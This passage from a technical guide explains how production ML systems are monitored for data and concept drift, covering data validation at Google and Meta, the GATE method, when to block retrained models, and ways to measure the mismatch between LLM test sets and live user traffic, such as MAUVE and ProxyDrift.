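To watch for a rise in legal questions, the shop can set f to 1 for a legal question and 0 for any other request. Legal questions normally make up 5% of requests, so the return is 0.95 for a legal question and −0.05 for any other request. With λ = 0.5, a legal question multiplies the total by 1.475 and any other request multiplies it by 0.975. At the normal share, these multipliers average exactly 1, so the bets make no money on average and the expected total after t requests is t, the number of units staked. The total therefore takes at least 1,000 requests on average to reach an alarm threshold of 1,000. If the share of legal questions rises to 15%, the average multiplier becomes 1.05 and the total tends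 to grow exponentially.

The guarantee still holds if the monitor updates f from past cases, provided it sets f before the next case arrives. This is useful because a team rarely knows in advance what will change. In practice the calibration set gives only an estimate of the normal average, so the guarantee is approximate and improves as the set grows. Sets of 30 cases were enough in the researchers' experiments, but they may be too small for rare events. A random set of 30 requests has a 21% chance of containing no legal questions. If it contained none, the shop's total could never fall and would always reach 1,000 within 1,000 requests.

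In tests on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and doctors' notes, monitors that adapted f generally raised the alarm sooner than monitors that kept it fixed, at the same false-alarm setting. The doctors' notes came from an AI tool used at the University of California, San Francisco, and the tool's maker had updated its model. Many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes, so the monitors had correctly detected an improvement.

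### Changes that leave the inputs alone

All the methods so far, when applied to inputs, miss pure concept shift, as the relabelled cat and dog pictures showed. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank stocks, proves that under strict concept shift, no alarm based only on scores calculated from the inputs can do better than chance. This limit also applies to monitoring the model's own confidence, because the same model gives the same confidence for the same input.

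Pure concept shift changes how labels relate to inputs but leaves the input distribution unchanged, so measures that don't use labels can't detect it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated this kind of shift in two application domains, and every label-free measure changed by exactly zero.

How much this matters depends on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) notes that people label a given picture much the same way everywhere, so image data mostly suffer from changes in the inputs. Concept shift is common in tabular data because they often lack variables that affect the outcome. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which customers in arrears will repay. If inflation or interest rates rise, the customers' recorded attributes may stay the same while their ability to pay falls.

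If the bank records the missing variable, the interest rate, the change becomes a shift in the inputs, as with the shop's returns policy. The bank still needs outcomes to measure the effect on repayments, because the distance does not measure it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes tests for concept shift that compare the model's errors in two periods instead of its inputs. *WATCH* (2025) combines the two approaches in a sequential monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and distinguishes concept shift from inputs too unfamiliar to adapt to.

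Even the error rate can hide a concept shift if the model gets worse on some cases and better on others, so teams should also check it within groups. Outcomes can arrive late, too. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, a bank that defines default as three missed payments within a year has to wait 12 months to find out how many of its new customers have defaulted.

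## Checking every batch without too many false alarms

A team that retrains its model every day has to decide within hours whether the latest batch of data is fit to train on, because any fault it misses will end up in the next model's training data.

### How a fault reaches the next model

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes an outage of this kind at Google. An engineer reorganised some code in the live system and accidentally set one feature to always be −1 for some users. Nothing crashed, because −1 is a valid integer, and the model kept making predictions, but they were less accurate for those users. The system logged its live inputs as the next day's training data, so the next model was trained on the bad values.

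A test on held-out data often misses such a fault because the held-out cases contain it too. Suppose half of a video service's viewers have the sound on and click on 10% of recommendations, while the other half are muted and click on 2%. A bug then starts recording every viewer as muted. A model trained on a day of this data learns that muted viewers click 6% of the time. The holdout comes from the same day, so its "muted" viewers also click 6% of the time, and the predictions look right on average. The model can no longer tell the two groups apart, which lowers its score a little, but perhaps not enough to fail the test.

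Fixing the bug then causes a second problem. Viewers who really are muted now get a prediction of 6% instead of 2%, and the model has never seen the value "sound on". Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe the same effect at Meta in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, with the example of a Facebook release with broken audio. They add that at many companies, models retrain before engineers can find and fix a bug. If a model retrains every six hours and the repair takes three days, 12 successive models learn from the faulty data.

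### Schemas

A schema lists what each feature should look like. A program can infer a first version from past batches, for example by recording each feature's type and the values it has taken. Engineers then edit it, because past batches may lack some valid values or already contain a fault. If the −1 values were present when the program inferred the schema, the schema would allow −1 until someone familiar with the feature changed its minimum to zero.

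These rules are for an invented shop's product-ranking model:

| Rule | Example | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Expected columns | Every batch has a "past purchases" column | Someone renames the column |
| Type | Past purchases is a whole number | The value arrives as the text "none" |
| Range | Past purchases is zero or more | A failed lookup returns −1 |
| Allowed values | Country is one of 30 listed codes | An app sends "UK" instead of "GB" |
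| Share present | At least 95% of records have a country | An app stops sending the country |

Each rule catches only its own kind of fault. Of the rules in the table, only the range rule would catch the −1 values. If the failed lookup returned 0 instead, the values would pass all five rules, because many customers have bought nothing before. The team could catch that fault only by noticing that the share of zeros had jumped.

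Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues examined 30 days of alarms from more than 700 pipelines at Google. The most common alarm, for a column missing from the schema, fired in about 10% of the pipelines, and teams resolved about two-thirds of those cases. An alarm for a feature present in too few records fired in about 3%, but teams resolved more than four-fifths of those. Alarms for the wrong data type were rarer, and teams resolved all of them.

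These 2019 figures suggest that engineers act on simple alarms when the cause is clear, but the figures don't show how many faults the rules missed. An alarm may also stop because someone has edited the schema to allow the new data, which is right when a column was added deliberately but wrong when the data is faulty.

### Why engineers at Meta silenced their alarms

Meta's existing schema checks did not reliably catch the failures that damaged its models. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers also had to list the features and rules for each pipeline, which became unsustainable as the data and staff changed. Many engineers were responsible for features they had not created, so they had little basis for choosing limits.

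The company then encouraged teams to monitor completeness, the share of records in which a feature has a value. If a feature's completeness fell by more than 30%, the engineer on call received a notification. So many of these alarms were false that engineers silenced them. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took months, the best setting varied greatly between datasets, and they eventually abandoned the method.

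The number of features explains much of the problem. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), a shorter account of the same work, describes hundreds of pipelines, with tens of thousands of features in a dataset. If each of 20,000 features raised just one false alarm every 1,000 days, engineers would get 20 a day. At that scale, some features are also broken at almost any time, and many of them hardly affect the model's predictions. An alarm about one of these is correct but gives engineers nothing urgent to do.

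Features that record nearly the same thing produce extra alarms. A video service might have separate features for whether someone watched for one second, two seconds and five seconds, so one fault in the video player triggers an alarm for each.

### A limit that moves with the data

Instead of using the same 30% threshold for every feature, a team can set limits from each feature's recent history. Shankar and colleagues give a formula for the normal range of a daily statistic Q, such as completeness:

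average of Q over the past seven days ± z · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of those seven values, a measure of how much they vary, and z sets how far from the average a value may be. A larger z causes fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

Two invented features show the difference, with z = 3:

| | Completeness over the past seven days | Normal range | Today | 30% rule | Moving limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
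| Country | 96, 97, 95, 96, 97, 95, 96% | 93.7–98.3% | 90% | No alarm | Alarm |
| Gift message | 40, 60, 50, 40, 60, 50, 50% | 27.3–72.7% | 34% | Alarm | No alarm |

Country is normally so steady that a fall of six points is suspicious, while gift messages vary widely from day to day.

However, a moving limit can stop detecting a fault that lasts more than a day, because the faulty values enter the history used to calculate it. If country stays at 90% for a second day, the past seven values include the first bad day. The average falls to 95.1%, the standard deviation triples and the normal range widens to 88.4–101.8%, so the alarm stops while the fault continues. A team can prevent this by leaving days with known faults out of the calculation.

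Weekly patterns cause a similar problem. If a feature is much lower at weekends, the range has to be wide enough to include both weekday and weekend values, so a value as low as a weekend's may raise no alarm on a Tuesday.

### How GATE groups features

Shankar and colleagues developed a method called GATE that compares whole days and treats related features as a group. It has five steps:

1. **Summarise each day.** For every feature, the system stores six numbers: completeness, the average, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share taken by the most common value, and the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's. Later steps use these summaries instead of the raw data, which can run to several petabytes (millions of gigabytes).
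2. **Put the numbers on one scale.** The system expresses each number as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its average over the past seven days. This allows a comparison between, say, a click count in the millions and a share between 0 and 1.
3. **Group related features.** Using about a month of summaries, a program puts features whose numbers tend to rise and fall together into the same group. Each feature belongs to exactly one group.
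4. **Average within groups.** The system ignores the sign of each z-score and averages the scores across the group. A day is then described by six numbers per group.
5. **Compare with earlier days.** The system measures how far the new day is from the most similar earlier days, leaving out those known to be bad. It raises an alarm if this distance is unusually large compared with previous days' distances.

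The third and fourth steps prevent a large set of near-identical features from dominating the result. The fifth step handles expected patterns better than a weekly average does, because an ordinary Saturday can match earlier Saturdays.

Grouping also makes the cause easier to find. At Meta, one model's performance had dropped, and engineers had spent several days looking for the reason. The model had more than 10,000 features, most of which had at least one unusual statistic. Many feature names in the group that GATE ranked most unusual referred to audio, which pointed the engineers to a sound-related bug.

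But averaging can hide a fault in a single feature. Suppose 99 features in a group of 100 have an ordinary z-score of 0.8 and one has a score of 15. The group's average is 0.94, barely above normal. Shankar and colleagues write that an engineering bug typically breaks one feature. If that feature matters to the model, a schema rule or a separate limit for it may catch a fault that GATE misses, so a team has reason to keep such checks alongside GATE.

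### The test on Instagram data

The researchers tested GATE on two datasets from Instagram. Each covered about a month in summer 2022 and had at least 20,000 features. The models predicted whether a user would click on a recommended post or video.

An alarm counted as true if at least one of three things happened that day:

- The model's loss on live predictions rose by a set amount above its average for the previous seven days.
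- Its predicted probabilities differed too much from how often users actually clicked.
- The number of clicks fell by a set amount below its seven-day average.

The researchers used three levels of severity, and an engineer checked that the days they labelled as failures had real problems that needed fixing. Because they defined failure in terms of performance and clicks, a true alarm does not prove that the data were faulty; clicks could also fall because users' interests had changed.

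The main measure was precision at 90% recall. The researchers set each method's threshold so that it caught 90% of the bad days, then compared the share of each method's alarms that were true. The baseline was an earlier method by Redyuk and colleagues. It also compares each day's summary with similar earlier days, but it doesn't group features or adjust for their recent history.

Precision averaged 2.9 times the baseline's on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second, or 2.1 times overall. Suppose, for example, that a pipeline has ten bad days in 100 and a method catches nine of them. At 30% precision, the method raises 30 alarms, 21 of them false. At 63% precision, 2.1 times as high, it raises about 14, five of them false.

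The gain was smaller on the second dataset partly because there was less room for improvement. At the mildest severity level, 59% of its days counted as failures, so an alarm every day would have been right 59% of the time, and no method could be right more than 1.7 times as often. Shankar and colleagues say most of Meta's pipelines fail much less often, which makes the first dataset more representative.

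That dataset is small, though. At the highest severity level, about five days (17%) were failures, so one more missed failure or false alarm could change the result considerably. The researchers also chose each threshold knowing which days had been bad, whereas a team running a live system has to choose it in advance. GATE needed at least a week of data before its alarms became meaningful. On the second dataset, the baseline scored slightly higher than GATE on average precision, which combines results across all thresholds.

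The study also compared simpler methods, including a test based on the Wasserstein distance. This distance adds up the whole gap between two distributions, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes only the largest gap. The Wasserstein test matched GATE's precision on the most severe failures in the first dataset, but was too slow for more than about 10,000 features. GATE took about five seconds to score a day's data, or 50 seconds including the grouping. For a pipeline with only a few features, the researchers suggest a simple completeness check may be preferable.

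### When to block a retrained model

An alarm is useful only if the team knows how to respond. The team usually has to decide whether to release the newly trained model or keep the old one. Blocking too many new models leaves an outdated one in use, while blocking too few means releasing models trained on faulty data.

The right balance depends on how quickly the model ages. Let q be the probability that the new data are bad, B the accuracy lost by releasing a model trained on bad data, and S the accuracy lost by keeping the old model for another day. Releasing the new model costs q · B on average, while keeping the old one costs S whether or not the data are bad. The team should therefore block the new model when

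q > S / B

Suppose a model trained on bad data loses ten percentage points of accuracy and an old model loses one point a day. The team should block a batch whenever the probability that its data is bad exceeds 10%. If the old model loses five points a day, as it might where new advertisements arrive constantly, the threshold rises to 50%. Blocking for several days in a row does more harm, since the old model keeps losing accuracy.

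A team can set a higher threshold for calling an engineer than for blocking a model. Blocking can be worthwhile even if only one alarm in five is right, but engineers who receive four false alarms for every true one may start to ignore them, as they did at Meta. A team could block the model automatically, rerun the check on the next batch, and call an engineer only if the problem persists or is severe. It could also leave the suspect day out of the training data and continue training on the rest.

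### Checks for an application that trains nothing

The shop's support assistant uses a finished model, so a fault in its inputs can't spread through retraining, but it can spread through the test set. Suppose the order service fails for a day, the live code turns each failure into an empty list of orders, and the team adds that day's conversations to its tests. If staff write the expected answers from the logged inputs, they will mark "You have no orders" as correct, and the assistant will pass the test by repeating the mistake.

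The team can write a schema for the complete request. Every request should contain the current system prompt, a returns question should come with at least one retrieved document, and an order status should be one of the values the order service uses. The code should record a failed lookup separately from a customer with no orders. A moving limit on the share of empty order lists would reveal a sudden rise even if each list were valid.

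### How much evidence supports monitoring tools

GATE's 2.1-fold gain comes from stored data. The researchers also say that the method reduced alarm fatigue for engineers on call, but they give no figures for this. Such evidence is still more than most monitoring tools have. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers, preprints and the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Of these, 78 presented a method or tool:

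| Evidence that the method or tool works | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Tests on stored data or in controlled settings | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 were outside the academic literature, and most of these were tool websites. A buyer therefore often has no published evidence of how many faults a tool catches or how many false alarms it raises. The table doesn't show that these tools fail, since a company may have tested its product without publishing the results. The review is also incomplete, since it includes neither account of GATE.

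False alarms remain a common complaint. Fifteen sources reported problems with alarm quality or thresholds, and 19 offered a remedy, such as thresholds that adapt to the data. Naveed and colleagues still list repeated alarms, false alarms and multiple alarms from a single failure as unsolved. More sources, 31, reported difficulty finding which part of a system had caused a failure.

Evidence is especially limited for tools that monitor language-model applications. Of the 50 sources that covered generative AI, 33 were tool websites. Some of these sites report thousands of customers or billions of monitored outputs, but these numbers don't measure how accurate a tool's alarms are.

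Naveed and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on past incidents or deliberately introduced faults before relying on it. The shop's team could copy a week of logged requests, replace 5% of the order lists with empty ones, and see whether the alarm fires. They could also run the same check on several ordinary weeks to see how often the alarm fires when nothing is wrong.

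## Comparing what users write with the test set

A schema check can confirm that every request to the shop's assistant contains a message, but a valid message may still be very different from those in the test set. The distance measures used for tables don't apply directly to text either, because text has no columns until someone decides what to count.

### Structural and semantic skew

Yan and colleagues count differences in formatting, casing, typos and sentence fragments as structural skew, and differences in meaning or context as semantic skew. Length, language and the number of messages also belong with structure, since they can change while the request stays the same. These invented pairs show both kinds for the shop:

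| What differs | Test prompt | Live prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Structural** | | |
| Casing and punctuation | "Where is my order?" | "where is my order" |
| Typos | "Can I return these shoes?" | "can i retrun these shoes" |
| Fragments | "My parcel arrived damaged. What should I do?" | "parcel damaged" |
| Length | A complaint in one sentence | The same complaint inside a pasted email thread |
| Language | "How long does delivery take?" | "¿Cuánto tarda el envío?" |
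| Number of messages | The problem and order number together | The problem first, the order number two messages later |
| Format | {"items": ["shoes", "coat"]} | ["shoes", "coat"] |
| **Semantic** | | |
| Topic | "How do I return a coat?" | "Does the coat's warranty apply in Norway?" |
| Intent | "What is your returns policy?" | "Write a complaint about your returns policy" |
| Context | "Can I return this?" from the buyer | "Can I return this?" from someone who received it as a gift |

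A team can often fix structural skew by rewriting its existing prompts and keeping the expected answers. To fix semantic skew, it needs to write new prompts and work out the answers to them.

Some differences fall under both headings. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, notes that a single missing dot in a user's misspelling can change a word's meaning. Splitting a request over several messages looks like a structural difference, and Laban and Hayashi measured a resulting drop in scores. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes that drop to a gap between what users mean and what models infer. Adding a step that rewrote users' messages as explicit instructions recovered a significant part of the loss.

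### How much surface changes affect results

Typing errors still lower the scores of strong models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one in ten words in benchmark questions, either replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. The benchmarks covered reading, everyday physics, continuing a text, and arithmetic.

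| Model | Original questions | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (a small open model) | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

A typo breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, and the researchers found that this fragmentation predicted which answers would go wrong. Longer prompts did not cause the errors, since inserting "um" or "you know" barely changed the scores of the four small open models. Running a spell-checker first did not reliably help.

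However, some of the edits changed the question itself. When a character swap altered a number in an arithmetic problem, the open models went from right to wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise. If a price of $12 becomes $21, nobody can recover the original price.

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) left the numbers in the questions unaltered in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* and found smaller losses. Across five open models, six kinds of typing error lowered accuracy by an average of 3% of its original level. Text rewritten to resemble dictated speech lowered it by 9.7%. The largest loss, 24%, came from imitating a dictation tool that condenses what the user said. That loss was 15% when the researchers counted only questions that a judge model rated as unchanged in meaning.

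The two studies found different effects of reasoning. In Hu and colleagues' test, letting Qwen3-8B reason first cut its loss from neighbouring-key errors from 6.8 percentage points to 1.8, whereas GPT-5.4's loss grew. The protected numbers can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.4's largest loss with reasoning, 23 points, came on the text-continuation questions, where numbers rarely matter. Both comparisons are small, with 164 questions for Qwen3-8B and 400 for GPT-5.4, and used artificial errors, so a team has to test its own model on errors its users make.

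The type of error matters in other languages too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) found that replacing characters lowered accuracy substantially, but replacing a word with a homophone, a common mistake when typing Japanese, lowered it by only 0.4 points.

Surface changes can also alter which model looks best. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting requests by what the user wants, a task much like the shop's. Qwen2-7B scored highest on clean text, but typos lowered its score nearly nine times as much as they lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, which fell by 1.3 points. The test used one random set of typos, so the ratio is rough, but a team that compared models on clean prompts could easily choose the wrong one.

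Developers' own wording has similar effects. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, making the instructions more or less specific typically changed a model's overall score by 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Because many models had nearly equal scores, this moved some of them by up to seven places in the ranking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test whose instructions contained a literal placeholder where the answer should go. Four of ten models misread it, and removing it restored valid answers from all four.

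### Counting surface features

The simplest check uses a program to record basic features of each message: its length, language and position in the conversation, whether it contains code or a table, and whether it has capital letters and punctuation. The team can then use the methods for tabular data to compare the shares or averages in the test set with those in live messages. If 3% of test prompts and 40% of live messages are entirely in lower case, the difference is clear without a sophisticated test.

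*POaaS* (2026), a system that lightly edits prompts for small models, gives concrete rules for scoring untidy text:

- 0.04 for each match with a list of common misspellings and typing errors, up to eight matches
- 0.05 if a message begins with a question word such as "where" but has no question mark
- 0.05 if a message of more than 20 characters is almost entirely in capitals or in lower case
- 0.08 if more than 35% of the words, leaving out common ones such as "is", have at most two letters

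The message "where is my oder placed last wensday" scores 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.18 if the list contains both misspellings. The total is convenient for ranking messages, but a team comparing datasets should keep the counts separate, because a rise in typos and a fall in missing question marks could cancel out.

Counts miss typos that form real words, such as "form" for "from", and rules written for English miss most errors in other languages. Counts also don't reflect what a message is about, so "How do I return a coat?" and "How do I contest a bill?" have almost identical counts.

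### Clusters of similar messages

A team can use embeddings to compare the subjects of user texts and test texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model calculates to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The team then usually groups the texts with k-means clustering, which picks k points as provisional centres, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

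The team should cluster the test prompts and live messages together and calculate each cluster's share of both sets. If it clustered them separately, the clusters in one set would not correspond to those in the other. If a cluster holds 5% of live messages but no test prompts, reading 20 of its messages might show that they all concern gifts without receipts, and the team would then know which tests to write. Yan and colleagues suggest clustering each input together with the system's output, which could also reveal a change in the answers.

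The number of clusters involves a trade-off between detail and reliability. With four clusters, messages about gifts without receipts would be grouped with other returns. With 500 clusters and 1,000 messages in each set, the average cluster has only two messages from each set, so much of the difference between the two sets' shares in a cluster is due to chance.

Embeddings also miss some differences between texts. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) altered texts and found that the clusters responded to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes. Clusters can therefore match even if every live message has typos and no test prompt does, so a team still needs the counts.

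Simple embeddings lose even more information. One method averages the vectors of a text's words, so "refund the shoes and keep the coat" and "refund the coat and keep the shoes" get the same embedding. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) still found that such averages ranked text generators about as well as embeddings from the language model GPT-2 did. An embedding can therefore be good enough to compare collections of text even if it doesn't distinguish between some individual requests. An embedding of the message alone also can't show that a customer's order record was empty.

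### How MAUVE works

MAUVE reduces the comparison of clusters to one number. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to measure how closely machine-written text resembles human writing, and Seegmiller and Preum later applied it to user prompts. For a test set and live traffic, the calculation has six steps:

1. **Sample** texts from both sets.
2. **Embed** each text with the same language model.
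3. **Cluster** all the embeddings together. The researchers used 500 clusters by default, with 5,000 machine-written texts in each experiment.
4. **Count** each cluster's share of the live messages, P, and of the test prompts, Q.
5. **Mix** the two sets of shares in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture, calculate how far P and Q each lie from R.
6. **Draw a curve** through the resulting points and take the area under it, which is the MAUVE score.

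The distance in step 5 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P|R) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

It is large when live messages are common in clusters where the mixture has few. As with the Jensen–Shannon distance, comparing each set with a mixture avoids infinite results when a cluster is empty on one side. Each point on the curve has the coordinates

( exp(−c · KL(Q|R)), exp(−c · KL(P|R)) )

where c is a scaling constant, normally 5. Identical sets put every point at (1, 1), so the area is 1.

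The shop's four types of request can serve as clusters. With an equal mixture, the two divergences are 0.018 and 0.014, which gives the point (0.91, 0.93). Repeating this for other mixtures gives an area of about 0.98. By this measure the test set and live traffic look almost the same, although legal questions have tripled and the assistant gets most of them wrong. Splitting the four clusters into narrower ones can lower the score but never raise it, so the score depends on how finely the team divides its data.

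A MAUVE score therefore means little without a baseline from random samples of the same traffic, calculated with the same sample size, clusters and value of c. The team should also look at the cluster shares behind the score, because MAUVE doesn't distinguish a topic that only the test set contains, which wastes some effort, from one that only users raise, which can leave a failure undiscovered.

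Pillutla and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.95 between MAUVE scores and people's judgments of which GPT-2 settings produced the most human-like text. This correlation supports using MAUVE to compare writing, but it doesn't show whether the score predicts failures on new prompts.

### Reading samples and repeating runs

Someone who reads actual conversations can notice things nobody thought to count. Yan and colleagues each spend several hours a week looking at inputs and outputs. In their guide, they recommend reading a sample every day, adding this reading to the on-call rota and writing an automatic check as soon as a new kind of failure appears. They also point out that people change their idea of a good answer as they see more examples, so the grading rules need revising.

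Reading is slow, and small samples miss rare problems. If staff read 50 random conversations a day, a problem that affects 1% of traffic has a 39% chance of appearing on a given day and a 92% chance over five days. A problem that affects 0.1% of traffic has a 22% chance of appearing over five days. Staff can improve the odds by reading some random conversations and some from clusters that are much more common in live traffic than in the test set.

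A team can miss a failure if it runs a prompt only once, even if the prompt is representative. Suppose the assistant invents a discount in 2% of its answers to a question. Twenty runs have a 33% chance of exposing the fault, and 100 runs have an 87% chance. Yan and colleagues recommend repeated runs for this reason. A team can limit the extra runs by repeating only the prompts where a rare error would be serious. Repetition can't expose failures on requests missing from the test set.

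Repeated runs also show how much of a measured difference is noise. Hu and colleagues scored the same unaltered questions twice, using settings meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Small differences in computation still changed 7.5% of the answers from right to wrong or wrong to right. If a team adds typos and 8% of its answers change, that result therefore tells it little about the effect of the typos. A better measure is how many more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

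### Rebuilding a test set from traffic that staff can read

A team with access to its logs can draw a random sample of recent inputs, remove names and other personal details, and write the expected answers. It should leave the spelling and punctuation alone, because tidying them would reintroduce the structural skew.

A team can keep scores comparable by running the current assistant on both the old and new test sets. If the assistant scores 90% on the old set in both May and June, but 84% on the new set in June, the new questions account for the drop.

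Teams with few live messages can alter existing prompts instead. The tool *perturber* (2026) adds typos, makes requests wordier or simpler, and rewrites them in a casual, legal or childlike style. According to its documentation, free paraphrasing can also raise accuracy, so a change in score doesn't always measure damage. Each kind of alteration should be about as common in the test set as it is in live traffic. If 20% of customers make typos, putting typos in every prompt would create a new mismatch.

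### ProxyDrift and traffic that staff may not read

Many companies cannot let developers read any customer requests. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, the system Microsoft uses to work within this restriction on an assistant in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users.

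After each session, software inside the protected system labels the user's request on 21 dimensions. A language model handles 17 of them, and ordinary code measures the other four: length in words, length in characters, language and types of attached material. For the request "make me a budget sheet for the school trip, need it today", the labels might record an intent to create a document, an informal style, high urgency and a spreadsheet as the desired output. Only the labels leave the protected system, and a daily job adds them up.

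For each dimension, ProxyDrift calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance d between the label shares in production and in the test set. To make this easier to interpret, it shuffles the test set's shares among the labels 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances. The alignment is then

a = max(0, 1 − d / average shuffled distance)

Identical shares score 1, and a test set no closer to production than a random shuffle scores 0. For the shop's request types, d is 0.15 and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.34, so the alignment is 0.55. Levit and colleagues call scores below one third bad and scores of at least two thirds good, so the shop's score falls between the two.

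The shuffling can't serve as a significance test because it ignores the number of requests. Ten requests and ten thousand with the same shares get the same score. The formula also gives a misleading score when the test set's shares are equal. Suppose half the test queries are formal and half informal, while the split in production is 52% to 48%. Shuffling two equal shares changes nothing, so the shuffled distance equals the real one. The alignment is then 0, the worst possible score, even though the shares differ by only two percentage points.

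The overall score is a weighted average of the 21 alignments. Experts give each dimension a weight w, since a change in intent matters more than a change in formality. ProxyDrift then reduces the weight of dimensions that repeat information. It takes them in order of weight times entropy, a measure of how varied the labels are, and calculates each one's overlap with those before it:

overlap of i with j = mutual information of i and j / entropy of i

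discounted weight = w · max(0, 1 − 0.8 · total overlap)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about another. If knowing a message's length in words removes 90% of the uncertainty about its length in characters, length in characters keeps 28% of its weight. Without this discount, a change in message length would count almost twice.

### Generating test queries from labels

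The label counts can also guide the writing of a new test set. The simplest method draws each label independently in proportion to its share of traffic, but this creates combinations that users rarely produce. Suppose 5% of requests are for legal documents and 30% of all requests are casual, but only 2% of requests for legal documents are casual. Independent draws would make 1.5% of the test queries casual requests for legal documents, when the true share is 0.1%.

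ProxyDrift avoids this with a Chow–Liu tree, a method from 1968 for approximating how many variables depend on one another:

1. Calculate the mutual information between every pair of dimensions.
2. Keep the strongest links that connect all 21 dimensions without forming a loop. This always leaves 20 links.
3. Make the dimension with the most links the root.
4. Draw the root's label according to its share of traffic.
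5. Move outwards along the links, drawing each label according to its share among requests with the label already chosen for its parent.

Two corrections prevent the tree from fitting chance patterns in small samples. ProxyDrift multiplies the mutual information of each pair of dimensions by N / (N + 5m), where N is the number of requests with labels on both dimensions and m is the number of possible label pairs. For example, 25 intents and 21 subject areas give 525 possible label pairs, so with 2,625 requests the factor is one half. In step 5, ProxyDrift also pulls uncertain shares towards the overall average. The weight on the average is the square root of the p-value from a chi-square test of the difference between the share and the average, so a p-value of 0.25 gives each a weight of one half.

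A language model then turns each combination of labels into a query. The tree captures the strongest links between pairs of dimensions, but it can miss a pattern that involves three at once.

Levit and colleagues compared three test sets for creating Excel files with a week of production traffic from April 2026:

| Test set | Overall alignment |
|---|---|
| Old set, written by hand | 0.284 |
| Labels drawn independently | 0.897 |
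| Labels drawn with the tree | 0.917 |

The old set was a poor match on these dimensions, which is unsurprising because staff had written it to cover the product's functions. A judge model also gave the assistant lower scores on the synthetic set for accuracy (3.71 out of 5, down from 4.29) and reliability (3.44, down from 3.85). The researchers conclude that the old set had inflated the scores. That is plausible, but the synthetic queries could also be harder for reasons unrelated to real users, such as contradictory requirements.

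### Are matching labels enough?

The paper describes the synthetic sets in this comparison as sets of labels, and the program drew those labels from the same production shares it then compared them with. The scores of about 0.9 therefore show that the sampling worked, but not that the finished queries resemble users' requests. The score is also calculated for one dimension at a time, so it can't measure the tree's main advantage, more realistic combinations. The difference between 0.897 and 0.917 may be due to chance.

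In a round-trip check of the next stage, the generator wrote three queries from each of 450 sets of labels, and the classifier then labelled the queries. The average distance between the original and recovered labels was 0.282 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then merged labels that the models confused, dropped some dimensions, added others and rewrote the definitions, which reduced the distance to 0.158. However, they measured this improvement on the same 450 sets, and merging two labels removes a possible disagreement even if the queries become no more realistic.

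A more serious weakness of this check is that it can miss errors the two models share. If the classifier labels sarcastic complaints as positive, and the generator writes cheerful queries for that label, the labels will match after the round trip even though the test set contains cheerful queries where users wrote sarcastic ones.

The researchers also asked a language model to tell 100 human queries from 100 synthetic ones. Without guidance, it was right 54% of the time, close to chance, mainly because it labelled almost everything human. With a list of typical signs of synthetic text, its accuracy rose to 65%. The researchers attribute this gain to better recognition of human queries, but their figures show that the model recognised about 92% of those both times, while the share of synthetic queries it correctly identified rose from 16% to 39%. The synthetic queries therefore carried detectable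 signs. Some of these signs may come from the queries' labels, since the researchers designed the synthetic set to include rare labels.

The labels miss much of the structural skew. None of the 21 dimensions covers typos, missing punctuation or casing, although the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that typos alone can matter. The labels also don't describe the contents of attached documents, which the researchers leave to future work.

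A company could avoid this circularity with a modest amount of human data. Microsoft staff are already allowed to read several thousand requests from users who rated an answer. The company could match each request with a synthetic query that has the same labels, run the assistant on both and have people grade the answers. If the grades differ, something outside the labels affects answer quality. Microsoft could also train a classifier to tell the real queries from the synthetic ones, which is a harder test than having a general model judge them. To measure structural skew, a program inside the protected system could count typos and export only the rate.

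### Links to user ratings

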